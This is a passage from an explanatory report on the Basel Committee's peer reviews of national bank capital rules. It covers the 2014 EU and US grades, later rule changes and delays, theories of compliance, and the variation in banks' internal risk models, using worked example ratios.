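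The authorities considered the calculation too simple because the Basel standard would also have allowed banks to exclude some of the same exposures, at least temporarily. They also said the exclusion was comparable to a Basel transition, since the CRR required the EBA to issue guidelines by 2018 that would limit it. The Committee welcomed that provision when it announced the result, but the team had graded the rules in place in 2014, before the guidelines existed.

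#### Loans to small businesses

The CRR also multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized enterprises by 0.7619. The odd number comes from the structure of Basel III. The minimum for total capital, which includes weaker instruments as well as CET1, had stayed at 8% of risk-weighted assets, and the new buffer of 2.5% brought it to 10.5%. With the factor, the requirement for these loans goes back to where it was before:

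10.5% × 0.7619 = 8%.

A small-business loan that counts for 100 in risk-weighted assets would need capital of 10.5 under Basel III, including the buffer. In the EU it needed 8. The factor cancelled the buffer for small businesses, but the general requirement in the law still looked the same as in the Basel text, and the team graded the EU's rules on buffers "compliant".

If such loans make up 100 of the constructed bank's 500 of risk-weighted assets, the factor reduces the 100 to about 76 and the total to about 476. The bank then reports a ratio of 10.5% instead of 10%.

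The authorities told the team that they had introduced the factor in response to local economic conditions and would review it by 2017. The team did not dispute the economic case, but still classed the factor as a departure from both the letter and the spirit of the standard. Local conditions also do not fully explain the factor, because it applied to small businesses outside the EU as well. The team listed it as a material deviation in two components, the standardised approach and internal ratings, because it applied under both.

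### Disputes over capital, mortgages and co-operative banks

Several of the EU's other deviations involved a disagreement about what the Basel text required. One concerned banks that own insurers. If a bank counts its stake in an insurer as part of its capital while the insurer relies on the same money to cover its own risks, the group has used the money twice. Basel III therefore requires banks to deduct large stakes in insurers from their capital or to consolidate the insurer fully. In December 2011 the Committee added, in a list of frequently asked questions, that consolidation must produce a result at least as conservative as deduction. The EU let supervisors waive the deduction without that condition.

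The EU authorities argued that the Committee had added a new requirement without the proper process, and that the European Commission had already drafted its proposal in June 2011. The review team accepted that the Commission had acted in good faith, but held the EU to the Committee's current policy. The difference was material at two banks in one euro-area country. It was the only material deviation in the definition of capital, which the team graded "largely compliant".

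The argument over mortgages was about how to read one phrase. The Basel standard gave a home loan a risk weight of 35% if the property was worth substantially more than the loan. The CRR split larger loans in two. The part up to 80% of the property's value received the 35% weight, and the rest received 100%. For a loan of 90 on a house worth 100,

80 × 35% + 10 × 100% = 38.

The EU authorities thought that the first 80 was equally well protected whoever provided the other 10. The team replied that the house then offers no substantial margin over the loan as a whole, because the bank is funding part of the supposed cushion. The team also noticed that repayments first reduce the part of the loan with the 100% weight, so the first 10 repaid cuts risk-weighted assets by 10 and the next 10 by only 3.5. With two separate loans, the benefit would normally come more slowly. The team treated loan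 splitting as a material deviation. Both readings are defensible, but the team's is closer to the standard's stated purpose.

The team was more lenient on co-operative banks. CET1 capital is supposed to be permanent and the first to absorb losses, but Basel III allows some flexibility for banks owned by their members. In one group, the team found that some co-operatives marketed their shares to the public as redeemable and safe from losses in liquidation. It thought this went beyond the permitted flexibility, and the amounts were clearly material for these banks, but it left the issue out of the grade because the Basel text did not define how much flexibility was acceptable. It also noted that the structures had held up in earlier periods of stress. The authorities argued that redemptions were limited to the shares' nominal value, that supervisors could stop them, and that Basel III left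 the decision to local authorities.

Here the EU avoided a lower grade because the standard was unclear. On insurance, the Committee's clarification counted against the EU, though it came after the Commission's draft. A grade can therefore depend as much on how precisely the Committee has written a standard as on what the jurisdiction has done.

Many other deviations were too small to matter. For instance, EU law did not require CET1 instruments to be "common shares", but the team found that the instruments that supervisors had approved were ordinary shares, apart from exceptions that Basel III allows. The law also let national authorities waive a temporary floor on the capital requirements of banks with internal models. The nine member states confirmed that none had waived it for a bank in the sample, and the team graded the transitional rules "compliant". In both cases, the team considered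 how authorities were using the rule rather than its wording. This is sensible if the practice lasts, but a supervisor could later grant a waiver without any change in the law. The team recommended that future reviewers look again at the approval of CET1 instruments.

The EU authorities also argued, about the report as a whole, that all the banks in the sample remained well capitalised even after the team corrected their CET1 ratios for the differences it found. The team agreed that most major EU banks held far more capital than the Basel minimum. But current capital levels don't show whether EU rules meet the Basel standard, because a bank that holds extra capital today can later reduce its capital to the legal minimum.

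### The United States on the same day

The table shows how many components received each grade. The report on the United States covered 13 components instead of 14, because the American authorities had adopted only the most advanced of the methods for operational risk. The figures come from the Basel Committee's announcements of the results, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014) and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014).

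| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The two weak components in the United States were securitisation and the standardised approach to market risk. In securitisation, a bank creates securities from a pool of loans, and some of them bear losses before others. The Basel standard set the capital requirement for each security largely by its credit rating. The standardised approach to market risk covers losses from price changes on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades. It also used ratings to determine how much capital a bank needed for some debt securities.

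The Dodd-Frank Act's ban on credit ratings in US rules probably explains much of the difference in both areas. For securitisations, the agencies replaced ratings with a formula based on the capital requirement for the underlying loans, the share of those loans in arrears, and the order in which each security bears losses. Such a formula will be stricter than a rating for some securities and looser for others, and the Committee's method did not let the stricter cases offset the looser ones. A bank with many securities that the formula treated more loosely could report a noticeably higher capital ratio than under the Basel standard, even if the formula were no more lenient on average.

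European legislators set out to reduce the capital requirement for certain customers. The US Congress instead wanted to end regulators' reliance on rating agencies, which had given high ratings to many securities that failed in the crisis. A weaker capital requirement for some securities was a side effect. The reviewers graded both the EU and US departures by their effect on the ratios, regardless of the reason for them.

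The overall grade for the United States, "largely compliant", is harder to explain than the EU's. In 2014 that grade meant that a jurisdiction fell short only on minor provisions, yet two American components received the grade used when key provisions are missing or differences are material. The grades are consistent if a deviation can be important within securitisation but have a limited effect on a bank's total capital ratio, which is plausible for a bank that mainly lends. The Committee's announcement doesn't make this argument and only repeats the definition of the overall grade.

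In both reports, the overall grade was one notch above the worst component grade. Two years later, the Handbook made this the maximum a team could give. By that standard, the teams had given the EU and the United States the highest overall grades their component grades allowed.

### The UK in 2025 and the leverage ratio in 2026

The EU report covered the UK's rules in 2014, when the UK was one of the nine EU member states on the Committee. The first separate reports on the UK, in December 2025, completed the round of reviews on stable funding and large exposures. The Basel Committee (2025) found the UK's rules "largely compliant" with both standards. The UK's risk-based capital rules still have no separate grade.

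The first six leverage ratio reports appeared on 13 October 2026. Australia, Japan, Korea and Switzerland were "compliant", and Canada and the UK "largely compliant", according to *Schweiz erfüllt Regulierungsstandards für Bankenmindestkapital vollständig*, a Swiss news agency article on cash.ch. The leverage ratio has no risk weights, so countries have fewer ways to give a favoured type of loan a discount. They can still weaken the ratio, for example by leaving assets out of the total or by undercounting commitments that may become loans.

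The reviewers graded Korea's rules "compliant", the top grade, despite a small difference from the Basel standard. A bank that issues a letter of credit promises to pay an exporter if the importer does not. The leverage ratio counts a fixed percentage of that promise as an exposure, so at 20%, a letter of credit for 100 counts as 20. Korea used a different percentage from the Basel standard for some letters of credit. The reviewers considered the effect negligible and gave Korea the top grade overall and on each of the three components they assessed, as the Korean journalist 전 reported in *韓 은행 자본규제, 바젤위원회 평가서 최고등급 획득*.

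Korea's supervisor also amended its detailed rules during the review, according to *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), a newspaper article published under a headline that Korea had scored higher than the UK and Canada. Korea's grade was only one notch higher, and it was based on the rules as improved during the review.

### Which deviations the reviews find, and in which countries

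Most of the important deviations in the EU report favoured particular groups. Banks needed less capital to lend to small businesses, home buyers and governments, and to trade derivatives with some customers. Other concessions suited Europe's co-operative banks and its groups that combine a bank with an insurer. The exemptions were already in a published law, and the authorities explained and often defended them. The review added a comparison with the agreed text and, where the data allowed, an estimate of how much each exemption changed the banks' ratios. Outsiders would have struggled to produce such an estimate without the supervisors' figures.

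Departures may also depend on which banks a law covers. The Basel standards are for internationally active banks, while the EU applied one set of rules to thousands of institutions, many of them small and local. Legislators may have wanted to ease the rules for regional banks that lend to small businesses, and then extended the same relief to the global banks in the sample. A country that applies the Basel standards only to its largest banks can be lenient with the rest without lowering its grade, provided the reviewers accept its choice of which banks to include.

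The reviewers graded the EU's rules on internal models for market risk "compliant". They gave the same grade to its rules on the advanced method for operational risk, which also relied on banks' own models. They were assessing the conditions that the law set for using a model, not the accuracy of the model's estimates. A bank could meet every condition and still produce a risk estimate that was much too low.

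It is hard to tell from such grades whether reviewers treat powerful members more gently. The EU report is good evidence that they do not always. Authorities from nine EU countries sat on the Committee that published it, yet the EU still received a low grade, including a "non-compliant" grade for one component that its authorities' arguments did not change. On the other hand, both the EU and the United States received the best overall grades possible under the later one-notch limit, and the team did not let the co-operative banks' shares affect the EU's result. The evidence is consistent with reviewers reporting serious deviations openly but resolving doubtful points in the member's favour.

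A comparison between large advanced economies and emerging ones would need their grades on the same standard, and even then it would have to take account of how the method works. Materiality depends on the business that the sampled banks do. Suppose two countries pass the same exemption for derivatives. In one, the sampled banks are major dealers, and the exemption leaves 60 of risk-weighted assets out of a typical bank's total. In the other, the banks hardly use derivatives, and it leaves out 2. With reported figures of 50 and 500, as for the constructed bank,

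50 ÷ 560 = 8.9%

50 ÷ 502 = 9.96%.

The exemption makes a difference of more than a percentage point in the first country and probably lowers its grade, while the second country may be graded "compliant" with an identical law. An emerging economy with simpler banks therefore has an advantage on the most complicated parts of Basel III. This advantage reflects the actual risk to its banks, so it is not a flaw in the grade, but a better grade does not prove that a country's law is more faithful to Basel III.

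The first six leverage ratio reports do not help much with this comparison, because five of the six jurisdictions are long-established advanced economies and the sixth, Korea, is now usually counted as one. The next group should be more informative because it includes China and Indonesia as well as the EU and the United States.

### When the next grades are due

The leverage ratio round continues until 2028. A second round, on the revised rules for risk-weighted assets, overlaps with it and should end in 2030. The table follows the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*.

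| Expected publication | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland, UK | Hong Kong |
| Q2 2027 | China, EU, Indonesia, US | |
| Q4 2027 | Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa, Türkiye | Japan, Korea, Singapore |
| Q2 2028 | Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
| Q4 2028 | | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, UK |
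| Q2 2029 | | EU, Switzerland, US |
| Q4 2029 | | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
| Q2 2030 | | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye |

Hong Kong is due to be the first jurisdiction graded on the revised risk weights. In mid-November 2026 the Basel Committee still expected to publish its assessment by the end of the year, but had not yet listed it as complete.

The EU and the United States are among the later members to be reviewed, with reports due in the second quarter of 2029. The Committee agreed most of these standards in 2017 and set a deadline of January 2023 for putting them into effect, so the two grades will arrive more than eleven years after the agreement and six years after the deadline. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a team can review only final rules and several members adopted theirs late. But in the meantime, banks may operate under weaker rules whose effect no peer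 review has measured. If the Committee keeps to its timetable, the EU's grade of December 2014 will have stood for more than fourteen years before it is replaced.

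## Did governments change their rules after being reviewed?

Governments changed many rules in response to the reviews, but they made most of the well-documented changes while the assessors were still at work. Bank regulators could make most of these changes without their legislatures. In 2013 China corrected about 90 points in its rules, and Switzerland 20, before the Basel Committee published their grades. The record after publication is weaker. The EU kept the small-business discount and the derivatives exemptions that the reviewers criticised in 2014, and later widened the discount. The United States tightened its requirements for banks' internal ratings, but reported no change in the two areas where its grades were lowest.

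### Changes before the assessors start

A regulator that expects foreign experts to read its rules has a reason to correct them first. Regulators make some of these corrections during the self-assessment that opens each review. In their responses to the 2013 reports, both the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) and the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) wrote that their corrections addressed points they had found themselves as well as points the assessors had raised. The review deserves some credit for both kinds, since the regulators were examining their rules for the review.

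Earlier changes are harder to credit to peer review. Switzerland and China both issued their main Basel III rules in June 2012, five months after the Committee's oversight body endorsed the reviews, and put them into force on 1 January 2013. Basel III was due to start on that date anyway, so a regulator that kept to the schedule would have done the same without expecting a peer review.

Switzerland made one reform after its review that it had decided on beforehand. Alongside its Basel III rules, it still had the Swiss standardised approach, a set of capital rules dating from before Basel I. The assessors graded these older rules "materially non-compliant". FINMA had already decided to abolish them by the end of 2018, and only one of the 13 sampled banks was expected to use them from 2014. FINMA (2013) took the low grade as confirmation that it had been right to discontinue them. Someone who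 compared only the Swiss rulebooks of 2013 and 2019 could wrongly credit the review with removing the older rules.

### Corrections during the assessment

The clearest effects of the reviews are rectifications, which are changes that members make early enough to count towards the grade. The table compares two cases from the Basel Committee's reports on Switzerland and China.

| | Switzerland | China |
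|---|---|---|
| Rectifications | 20 | About 90 |
| Date of the changes | 10 May 2013 | 19 July 2013 |
| Cut-off date for the assessment | 13 May 2013 | 19 July 2013 |
| Legal form | Public notification by FINMA | Four regulatory notices |
| Components still only "largely compliant" | Definition of capital, internal ratings, disclosure | Standardised credit risk, disclosure |
| Overall grade | Compliant | Compliant |

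The dates are strong evidence that the reviews caused the changes, or at least determined their timing. FINMA published its corrections four weeks after the assessors' visit and three days before the deadline. The CBRC issued its notices on the deadline. The content of the corrections also supports this, because an annex to each report pairs them with the Basel paragraphs that the old rules had departed from.

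Rectifications can also raise a grade. Without them, the Swiss rules on the definition of capital would have been graded "materially non-compliant" instead of "largely compliant". The assessors called Switzerland's overall "compliant" grade a balanced judgement, and said the deciding factor was FINMA's commitment to correct the faults at once. The CBRC's notices also improved China's result, though the review team did not state what grade China would have received without them.

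Both regulators acted quickly by using instruments low in the legal hierarchy. One of the CBRC's four notices was a set of questions and answers. FINMA made its changes through published guidance, which the team reviewing Switzerland would not normally have accepted as the main basis for a Basel requirement. The team accepted it because Swiss banks and auditors treated such guidance as effective, and because FINMA had publicly committed to moving the changes into its circulars and into higher law during 2013 and 2014. Only one of the 20 changes belonged permanently in guidance. The Swiss grade therefore rested partly on FINMA's commitment, and the team wrote that future assessors would have to check whether FINMA had kept it.

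In October 2013, FINMA kept part of its promise by announcing amendments to four circulars, to take effect on 1 January 2014 with a transition until the end of June (FINMA 2013). The CBRC planned to move its notices into China's main capital rules at a regular revision in 2014–15.

Hong Kong and Mexico also amended their capital and liquidity rules during their assessments, according to The Philippine Star's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015). While the assessors were preparing the 2014 report, the EU dealt with several of their first findings as its banking agency and national supervisors filled in the details of the new law.

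### How many of the corrections mattered?

The Swiss and Chinese annexes do not mark which of the rectified deviations were material, so the material ones cannot be counted exactly. The descriptions show that the deviations varied greatly in importance.

The clearest case of a material departure from Basel in Switzerland concerned banks that used internal models to calculate the capital they needed for shareholdings. The Swiss rules departed from the Basel parameters and minimums, and the assessors found the effect material both on average and at one bank. FINMA corrected the rule and took immediate steps with the most affected bank. The correction probably changed how much capital at least one bank had to hold.

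Other corrections closed gaps that no bank was using. Swiss law did not rule out a joint-stock bank counting instruments other than common shares as CET1, the highest-quality capital. FINMA stated publicly that it would recognise only common shares at listed banks, which removed a future risk without changing any current ratio. Some of the remaining corrections fixed drafting errors. Switzerland had left out a rule that stops a loan to an unrated bank from receiving a lower risk weight than a loan to that bank's government, and FINMA said the omission was an oversight.

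Many of the Chinese corrections could not have affected any bank's reported ratio in 2013, because the CBRC had not yet approved any bank's internal models for credit, market or operational risk. Six banks had applied to use models for credit risk and six for market risk, but none had applied for operational risk. Yet the annex lists seven groups of corrections on operational risk, all on the advanced method, which no bank had applied to use. One set out how a bank could take account of its insurance. Some of these corrections may have become important later. The original rules would have removed a floor on the results of internal models three years after a bank received approval, although the Committee had agreed in 2009 to keep such floors indefinitely. By restoring the floor, the CBRC prevented a deviation that could have grown once banks started using models.

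The number of rectifications can thus give a misleading idea of their effect. Take again the constructed bank from the earlier sections, which has CET1 capital of 50 and reported risk-weighted assets of 500. Suppose its country's rules contain eleven deviations. Ten of them each leave 1 of risk-weighted assets out of the total, and the eleventh leaves out 50. If the regulator corrects the ten small ones, the ratios are

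reported before the review = 50 ÷ 500 = 10%

reported after the review = 50 ÷ 510 = 9.8%

under the Basel standard = 50 ÷ 560 = 8.9%.

The regulator has corrected 91% of the deviations but only a sixth of the missing risk-weighted assets. Correcting small deviations is still useful, because they can grow and banks may look for them, but a high correction rate does not show that the review dealt with the main problem.

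China also declined to correct some of the deviations that the assessors found. One was a fixed risk weight for loans to domestic banks, which was stricter than the Basel weight at the time. But the Basel weight would rise if rating agencies downgraded the Chinese government, and the Chinese weight would then be too low. The CBRC offered to revise the rule if the rating changed significantly. The assessors used the historical frequency of such downgrades to estimate the effect on the six largest banks. They expected it to be limited, but still lowered the grade for that component.

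Moody's and Standard & Poor's both downgraded China in 2017. The Committee's list of assessments contains no second peer review of China's risk-based capital rules, so no published review shows whether the CBRC followed through on its offer.

### What members report after publication

After publishing a grade, the Committee relies largely on members' own accounts of what they do next. Five members (Brazil, China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland) published the first follow-up reports in March 2015. Two years later the Basel Committee (2017) published reports from 14 jurisdictions. Each jurisdiction's authorities write their own report, and the Committee has stated that it has not "reviewed or evaluated" the reports.

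The last round, which the Basel Committee (2019) published that March, covered action up to the end of 2018. The Committee planned another for 2020 that would have covered the stable funding and large exposures standards for the first time, according to the announcement reproduced in Finadium's *Basel Committee publishes follow-up reports on Basel III implementation assessments*. The Committee's list of assessments does not include such a round.

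Under the current procedure, a member must report back only if it changes the relevant domestic rules, so it can leave a deviation in place without explaining why. The older reporting form also asked authorities to complete the main table only for findings they had acted on, and let them choose whether to describe plans for the rest. Such a table can show that a country made 30 changes without showing whether it was responding to 30 findings or 100.

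In the version of the American report that the Basel Committee published in March 2017, for example, the US agencies listed 30 entries in response to the assessment of December 2014. All 30 concern the conditions that banks must meet to use internal ratings for loans. None concerns securitisation or the standardised approach to market risk, the two components graded "materially non-compliant". Under plans for other findings, the agencies wrote "Nil". They reported nothing new for 2016, so all the changes date from the first year.

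Nineteen of the entries refer to binding rules, mostly amendments that the agencies published in July 2015, seven months after the assessment. One now forbids banks from moving borrowers between rating systems to reduce their capital requirements. Another requires banks to use a longer history of defaults and losses if they have one.

The other 11 entries refer to review programmes, which are lists of questions about a bank's rating system. For example, the Basel standard requires a bank to spread its borrowers meaningfully across its rating grades, and the American entry refers to a question about whether the bank has done so. Such a question may well lead a bank to comply, but a peer review team would have to decide whether the question counts as a binding rule under the Committee's seven tests. No team decided this before the Committee published the list.

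The reason for the gap in the American list is fairly clear. The agencies could amend the conditions for internal ratings on their own authority, but Congress had forbidden them to restore credit ratings to the rules on securitisation and market risk. They could still have made their substitute formulas stricter, and the report does not explain why they did not.

A second peer review of the same standard gives better evidence than a self-report because foreign experts can check whether earlier promises became law and whether new gaps have opened. The Committee's list identifies only two reviews as follow-up assessments. Japan had one in December 2016, four years after the first report on its capital rules, and Mexico had one in December 2023 on the Liquidity Coverage Ratio, the 30-day liquidity standard. Most other members have had peer reviews of further standards, but not a second review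 of the same one.

### What the EU did after 2014

In 2014 the EU authorities wanted to wait for the Committee to revise the charge for credit valuation adjustment (CVA) before they reconsidered the exemptions for derivatives. The Committee finished that revision in 2017 and adjusted it in 2020. When the EU next rewrote this part of its Capital Requirements Regulation, in 2024, it adopted a new method of calculating the charge but kept the exemptions. That it kept them after the standard was final suggests that uncertainty about the standard had not been the main reason for them.

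The discount for small businesses grew. The original law had allowed the factor of 0.7619 only if the customer owed no more than €1.5 million. The European Banking Authority reviewed the factor in 2016 and reported no evidence that it had increased lending to small businesses compared with large ones. Legislators nevertheless removed the ceiling in the 2019 revision. The factor of 0.7619 now applies to the first €2.5 million of a small business's debt, and a factor of 0.85, which gives a smaller discount, applies to anything above that.

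For a business that owes €5 million, the calculation is

2.5 × 0.7619 + 2.5 × 0.85 = 4.03.

The bank needs capital as if the loan were €4.03 million, a discount of about 19%. Under the earlier law, the same loan received no discount. The EU brought the change into force early, in 2020, to support lending during the pandemic, and kept the factor in the 2024 revision.

The EU rewrote the regulation twice in these years, so it could have changed these two provisions. It kept or widened them because legislators wanted to help small businesses and companies that use derivatives. A low grade from the Basel Committee put some pressure on legislators, but it brought no penalty, and European banks lost no business because of it. Legislators might have added further exemptions without the review, but there is no evidence in the revisions either way.

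### When the standard changes instead

A deviation can also shrink because the Committee rewrites the standard. The assessors had objected to the EU's practice of splitting large mortgages into two parts with different risk weights. In its final Basel III package of 2017, the Committee allowed countries to use a form of loan splitting, though with different weights and a lower cap on the well-secured part.

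The same package moved the Basel standard part of the way towards the EU's treatment of small businesses. Under the standardised approach, a loan of 100 to an unrated company normally counts as 100 in risk-weighted assets. The EU multiplies this by 0.7619 for small businesses, which reduces it to about 76, so the gap was about 24 when the assessors measured it in 2014. The Committee's new weight of 85% for smaller companies would narrow the gap to about 9, with the EU's factor unchanged.

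Something similar happened with the American rules on securitisation. In December 2014, the month of the US report, the Committee issued a revised securitisation standard that included a formula for countries that do not use credit ratings. The formula resembled the one the American agencies had already adopted, but was stricter. The Committee has since also replaced its old standardised approach to market risk, the other weak point in the US report.

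The Committee may have made these changes because it learned from the reviews that parts of its standards were badly designed. The CBRC made this point in its response to the Chinese report, suggesting that the Committee could use its discussions with national supervisors to improve future standards. Alternatively, members with large banking systems may have used their influence to bring the standard closer to their own laws. In either case, a government could get a better grade in a later review without changing its rules.

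### Delays to the final Basel III rules

Members that had already been reviewed still missed the January 2023 deadline for the final parts of Basel III. In March 2026 the Basel Committee's oversight body said that about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented these parts or would do so shortly, but fewer than half had finished by the end of September.

Progress varies by standard. In September, the revised rules on operational risk and the output floor were in effect about as widely as those on credit risk, and the revised CVA standard was in effect in nearly 70% of jurisdictions. The market risk rules were well behind, and only one more jurisdiction had put them into effect in the previous twelve months. The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete in the first half of 2027, more than four years late. Nearly all members have announced that banks must apply the rules by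 April 2027.

The EU, the UK and the United States account for much of the delay among the large banking centres. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the market risk rules twice, by a year each time, to January 2027. The UK delayed its package until January 2027, and its new rules on internal models for market risk until January 2028. The American agencies proposed their version in 2023, met strong opposition from banks, and issued a new proposal in 2026.

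These delays are connected. The European Commission said it postponed its rules to keep European banks on equal terms with competitors, chiefly American ones, whose rules were not yet settled. Concern about competition had been one reason for creating the peer reviews, but here it discouraged adoption, since no government wanted its banks to face the stricter rules first. The Committee could publish the delays, but it cannot give its temporary "non-compliant" grade for late market risk rules until 2028.

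### How much did the reviews cause?

An ideal test would compare reviewed members with similar unreviewed ones, but there are no unreviewed members because the Committee reviewed the capital rules of all its members between 2012 and 2016. Countries outside the Committee are a poor substitute because many have smaller banking systems, and they never committed to adopting the standards on the same terms.

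A researcher could instead compare members reviewed early with those still waiting, but this could understate the reviews' effect. Every member knew from January 2012 that a review was coming, so those still waiting already had a reason to improve their rules. They could also read the published reports on other countries and correct the same faults at home. In addition, the order of the reviews was not random, since the EU, Japan and the United States came first.

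Comparing different standards within one country might work better. The Committee began reviewing leverage ratio rules only in 2025, years after it had reviewed most other parts of Basel III. Korea had already been reviewed on capital, liquidity, stable funding and large exposures, but it amended its leverage rules only when the assessors examined them. This suggests that some gaps last until assessors check the specific rules that contain them, and that a general wish for a good reputation is not enough to close them. One country's correction is weak evidence, but the remaining leverage reports, due by mid-2028, will show whether other countries follow the same pattern.

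The evidence so far that reviews caused changes is strongest where both the timing and the content of a change match the review, as with the Swiss and Chinese rectifications. It is weaker for the American amendments of 2015, which also match the findings closely but are documented by a self-report. It is weakest for large reforms, which usually have several causes, including financial crises, elections, lobbying by banks and pressure from investors, who may distrust banks from a country with unusual rules.

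Other countries' choices can also cause deviations. Switzerland's material deviation in the treatment of shareholdings arose because it had earlier tried to align its rules with the EU's version of Basel II. Swiss banks benefited from having the same rules as their neighbours, but those rules departed from the international text. The review helped to reverse that choice, which is some evidence that a review can outweigh regional pressure when the regulator is willing to act.

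Governments also start with the easiest corrections. A regulator has little reason to refuse a correction if publishing a clarification is enough to close the gap and improve its country's grade. A provision that a parliament adopted to favour small businesses is harder to change because voters and companies support it. The high rate of correction during reviews therefore cannot be used to predict how governments will respond when a correction is difficult.

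### Why countries comply

Scholars of international law and politics disagree about what such a record means. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that failures to comply are usually caused by unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time that reforms take. On this "managerial" view, punishment is rarely useful, and the best response is to clarify the rules, discuss problems and help states solve them.

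Most of the rectifications fit this view well. In Switzerland and China, discussion among experts was enough to bring about the changes. Swiss officials had overlooked a provision and were willing to add it. Chinese officials had written rules that were shorter than the Basel text, and they supplied the missing details when the assessors asked.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that a high rate of compliance may show only that an agreement requires little. States may prefer commitments they would have met anyway. When an agreement requires them to give up something valuable, they are more tempted to cheat and will need a credible threat of punishment to resist. The success of discussions about easy commitments would then reveal little about whether discussion would work for hard ones.

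The Swiss and Chinese cases give this reply some support. At the time of the review, Swiss banks had an average CET1 ratio of about 15%, and Switzerland required total capital of around 19% from its two largest banks. Chinese banks had an average CET1 ratio of 10%, compared with a Chinese minimum of 7.5% and a Basel minimum of 7%, both including the buffer. A few small corrections would not have made the minimum hard to meet for most banks in either country, so the regulators could easily accept the assessors' findings.

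But in Basel III as a whole, the members agreed to more than their existing practice. It more than doubled the minimum CET1 ratio, and all the members reviewed adopted capital rules based on it. Governments might have raised capital requirements after the financial crisis in any case, so adoption does not prove that the agreement changed their behaviour. Each of the two theories seems to explain a different part of the record. Discussion worked when a deviation was accidental or easy to correct, and it achieved much less when legislators had chosen the deviation for its benefits.

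A country can also adopt a standard formally while its companies or regulators continue to behave differently. Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of how East Asian countries adopted international financial standards after the crisis of 1997–98. It is most attractive when real compliance would be costly for domestic firms and outsiders would struggle to detect the difference. The government can then gain a reputation for reform while sparing its banks the expense.

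China's written rules went beyond the Basel minimum, and *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (Peter Knaack, 2017) examines why. China set a higher CET1 minimum and applied the rules to all 511 of its commercial banks, including small domestic ones, though it needed to do neither to get a passing grade. That counts against the simplest version of mock compliance, although strict rules can also go unenforced. The assessors who graded China "compliant" in 2013 did not examine whether its banks classified bad loans properly, how they calculated their risk-weighted assets, or how effectively the CBRC supervised them.

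## What do banks do that a review of rules cannot see?

A bank can raise its reported capital ratio without any change in the law or in its loans, by lowering its own estimate of how risky the loans are. It can also shrink parts of its business for a few days around the date when regulators measure them. Researchers have found evidence of both practices, mostly in bank-level data that the Basel Committee's peer reviewers do not collect.

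### What the assessors leave unchecked

The Basel Committee says in its 2025 Handbook that it does not expect assessors to verify what banks do if the domestic rule complies with the standard. Assessors may meet bankers, but the implementation issues they discuss "should not be bank-specific".

Review teams use banks' figures to measure how much a deviation matters, but they rely on others to supply those figures. For the Basel Committee's 2014 report on the EU, the team used summary statistics from the European Banking Authority (EBA) without checking their quality, so any error in a bank's own risk estimates also distorted the team's estimate of materiality. If a weak rule leaves out loans that a bank's model counts as 50 of risk-weighted assets, and the model understates risk by a fifth, the team would put the missing amount at 50 when it is really 62.5 (50 ÷ 0.8).

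Where the rule contains no deviation, the team has no reason to ask for figures. The example bank from the earlier sections, with loans of 1,000 and CET1 capital of 50, reports a ratio of 12.5% instead of 10% if its internal model lowers the average risk weight from 50% to 40%. The borrowers are the same, and because the law still sets the same conditions for using a model, a peer review would give the country the same grade before and after. The new estimate may be sound, for instance because the bank has collected better records of past defaults. The bank's supervisor has to approve the model and should know whether it is sound, but a peer review does not examine the supervisor's decision.

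Small changes in a bank's estimates can produce a difference this large. For loans to companies, a formula in the Basel standard converts the bank's estimate of the probability of default within a year into a risk weight. The table shows the results for a loan with an average maturity of two and a half years on which the bank would lose 45% if the borrower defaulted.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight |
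|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 70% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 115% |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's annual probability of default from 1% to 0.5% reduces the loan's risk weight by about a quarter. If it has 200 such borrowers, it now expects one default a year instead of two. It could take several years to tell from the defaults which estimate was right, and in the meantime the bank would need less capital.

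### Different answers for the same assets

The Committee has looked at banks' estimates directly in a handful of thematic assessments. Two banks may report different average risk weights because one makes safer loans, which is how the system should work. To find out how much of the variation comes from the banks' methods instead, the Committee needed to compare their estimates of the same risks.

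To compare how banks measure trading risk, the Committee asked 15 large banks to run the same hypothetical portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives through their own models (*Analysis of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 2013). Because the positions were identical, any difference in the results came from the models or from requirements that supervisors had imposed on them. For a diversified portfolio that combined many of the positions, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million at one bank to about €34 million at another.

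Some of the spread came from supervisors, who can require a bank to multiply its model's output by a larger number if they have doubts about the model. Much of the rest came from a few modelling choices, such as how many years of market prices the bank used. A follow-up study at the end of 2013 used more complex positions and found that results generally varied more as complexity increased. The rules allowed these modelling choices, so a bank with a low result had not necessarily broken a rule.

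Loans are harder to invent, because a bank rates a borrower partly on what it knows about that borrower. For its first study of credit risk, in July 2013, the Committee instead used real governments, banks and large companies that were each borrowing from many banks. It asked 32 international banks for their estimates of how likely each borrower was to default and of the loss if it did. It then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change if the bank replaced its own estimates with the group's medians.

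The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others. They disagreed about how risky the borrowers were in absolute terms, and this is what determines the capital requirement. For a bank with a ratio of 10%, the differences could move the ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though 22 of the 32 banks were within 1 point of the benchmark. The constructed bank, with capital of 50, would report

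50 ÷ 417 = 12%

with the most optimistic practices in that range, and

50 ÷ 625 = 8%

with the most cautious. These are the same loans in both calculations.

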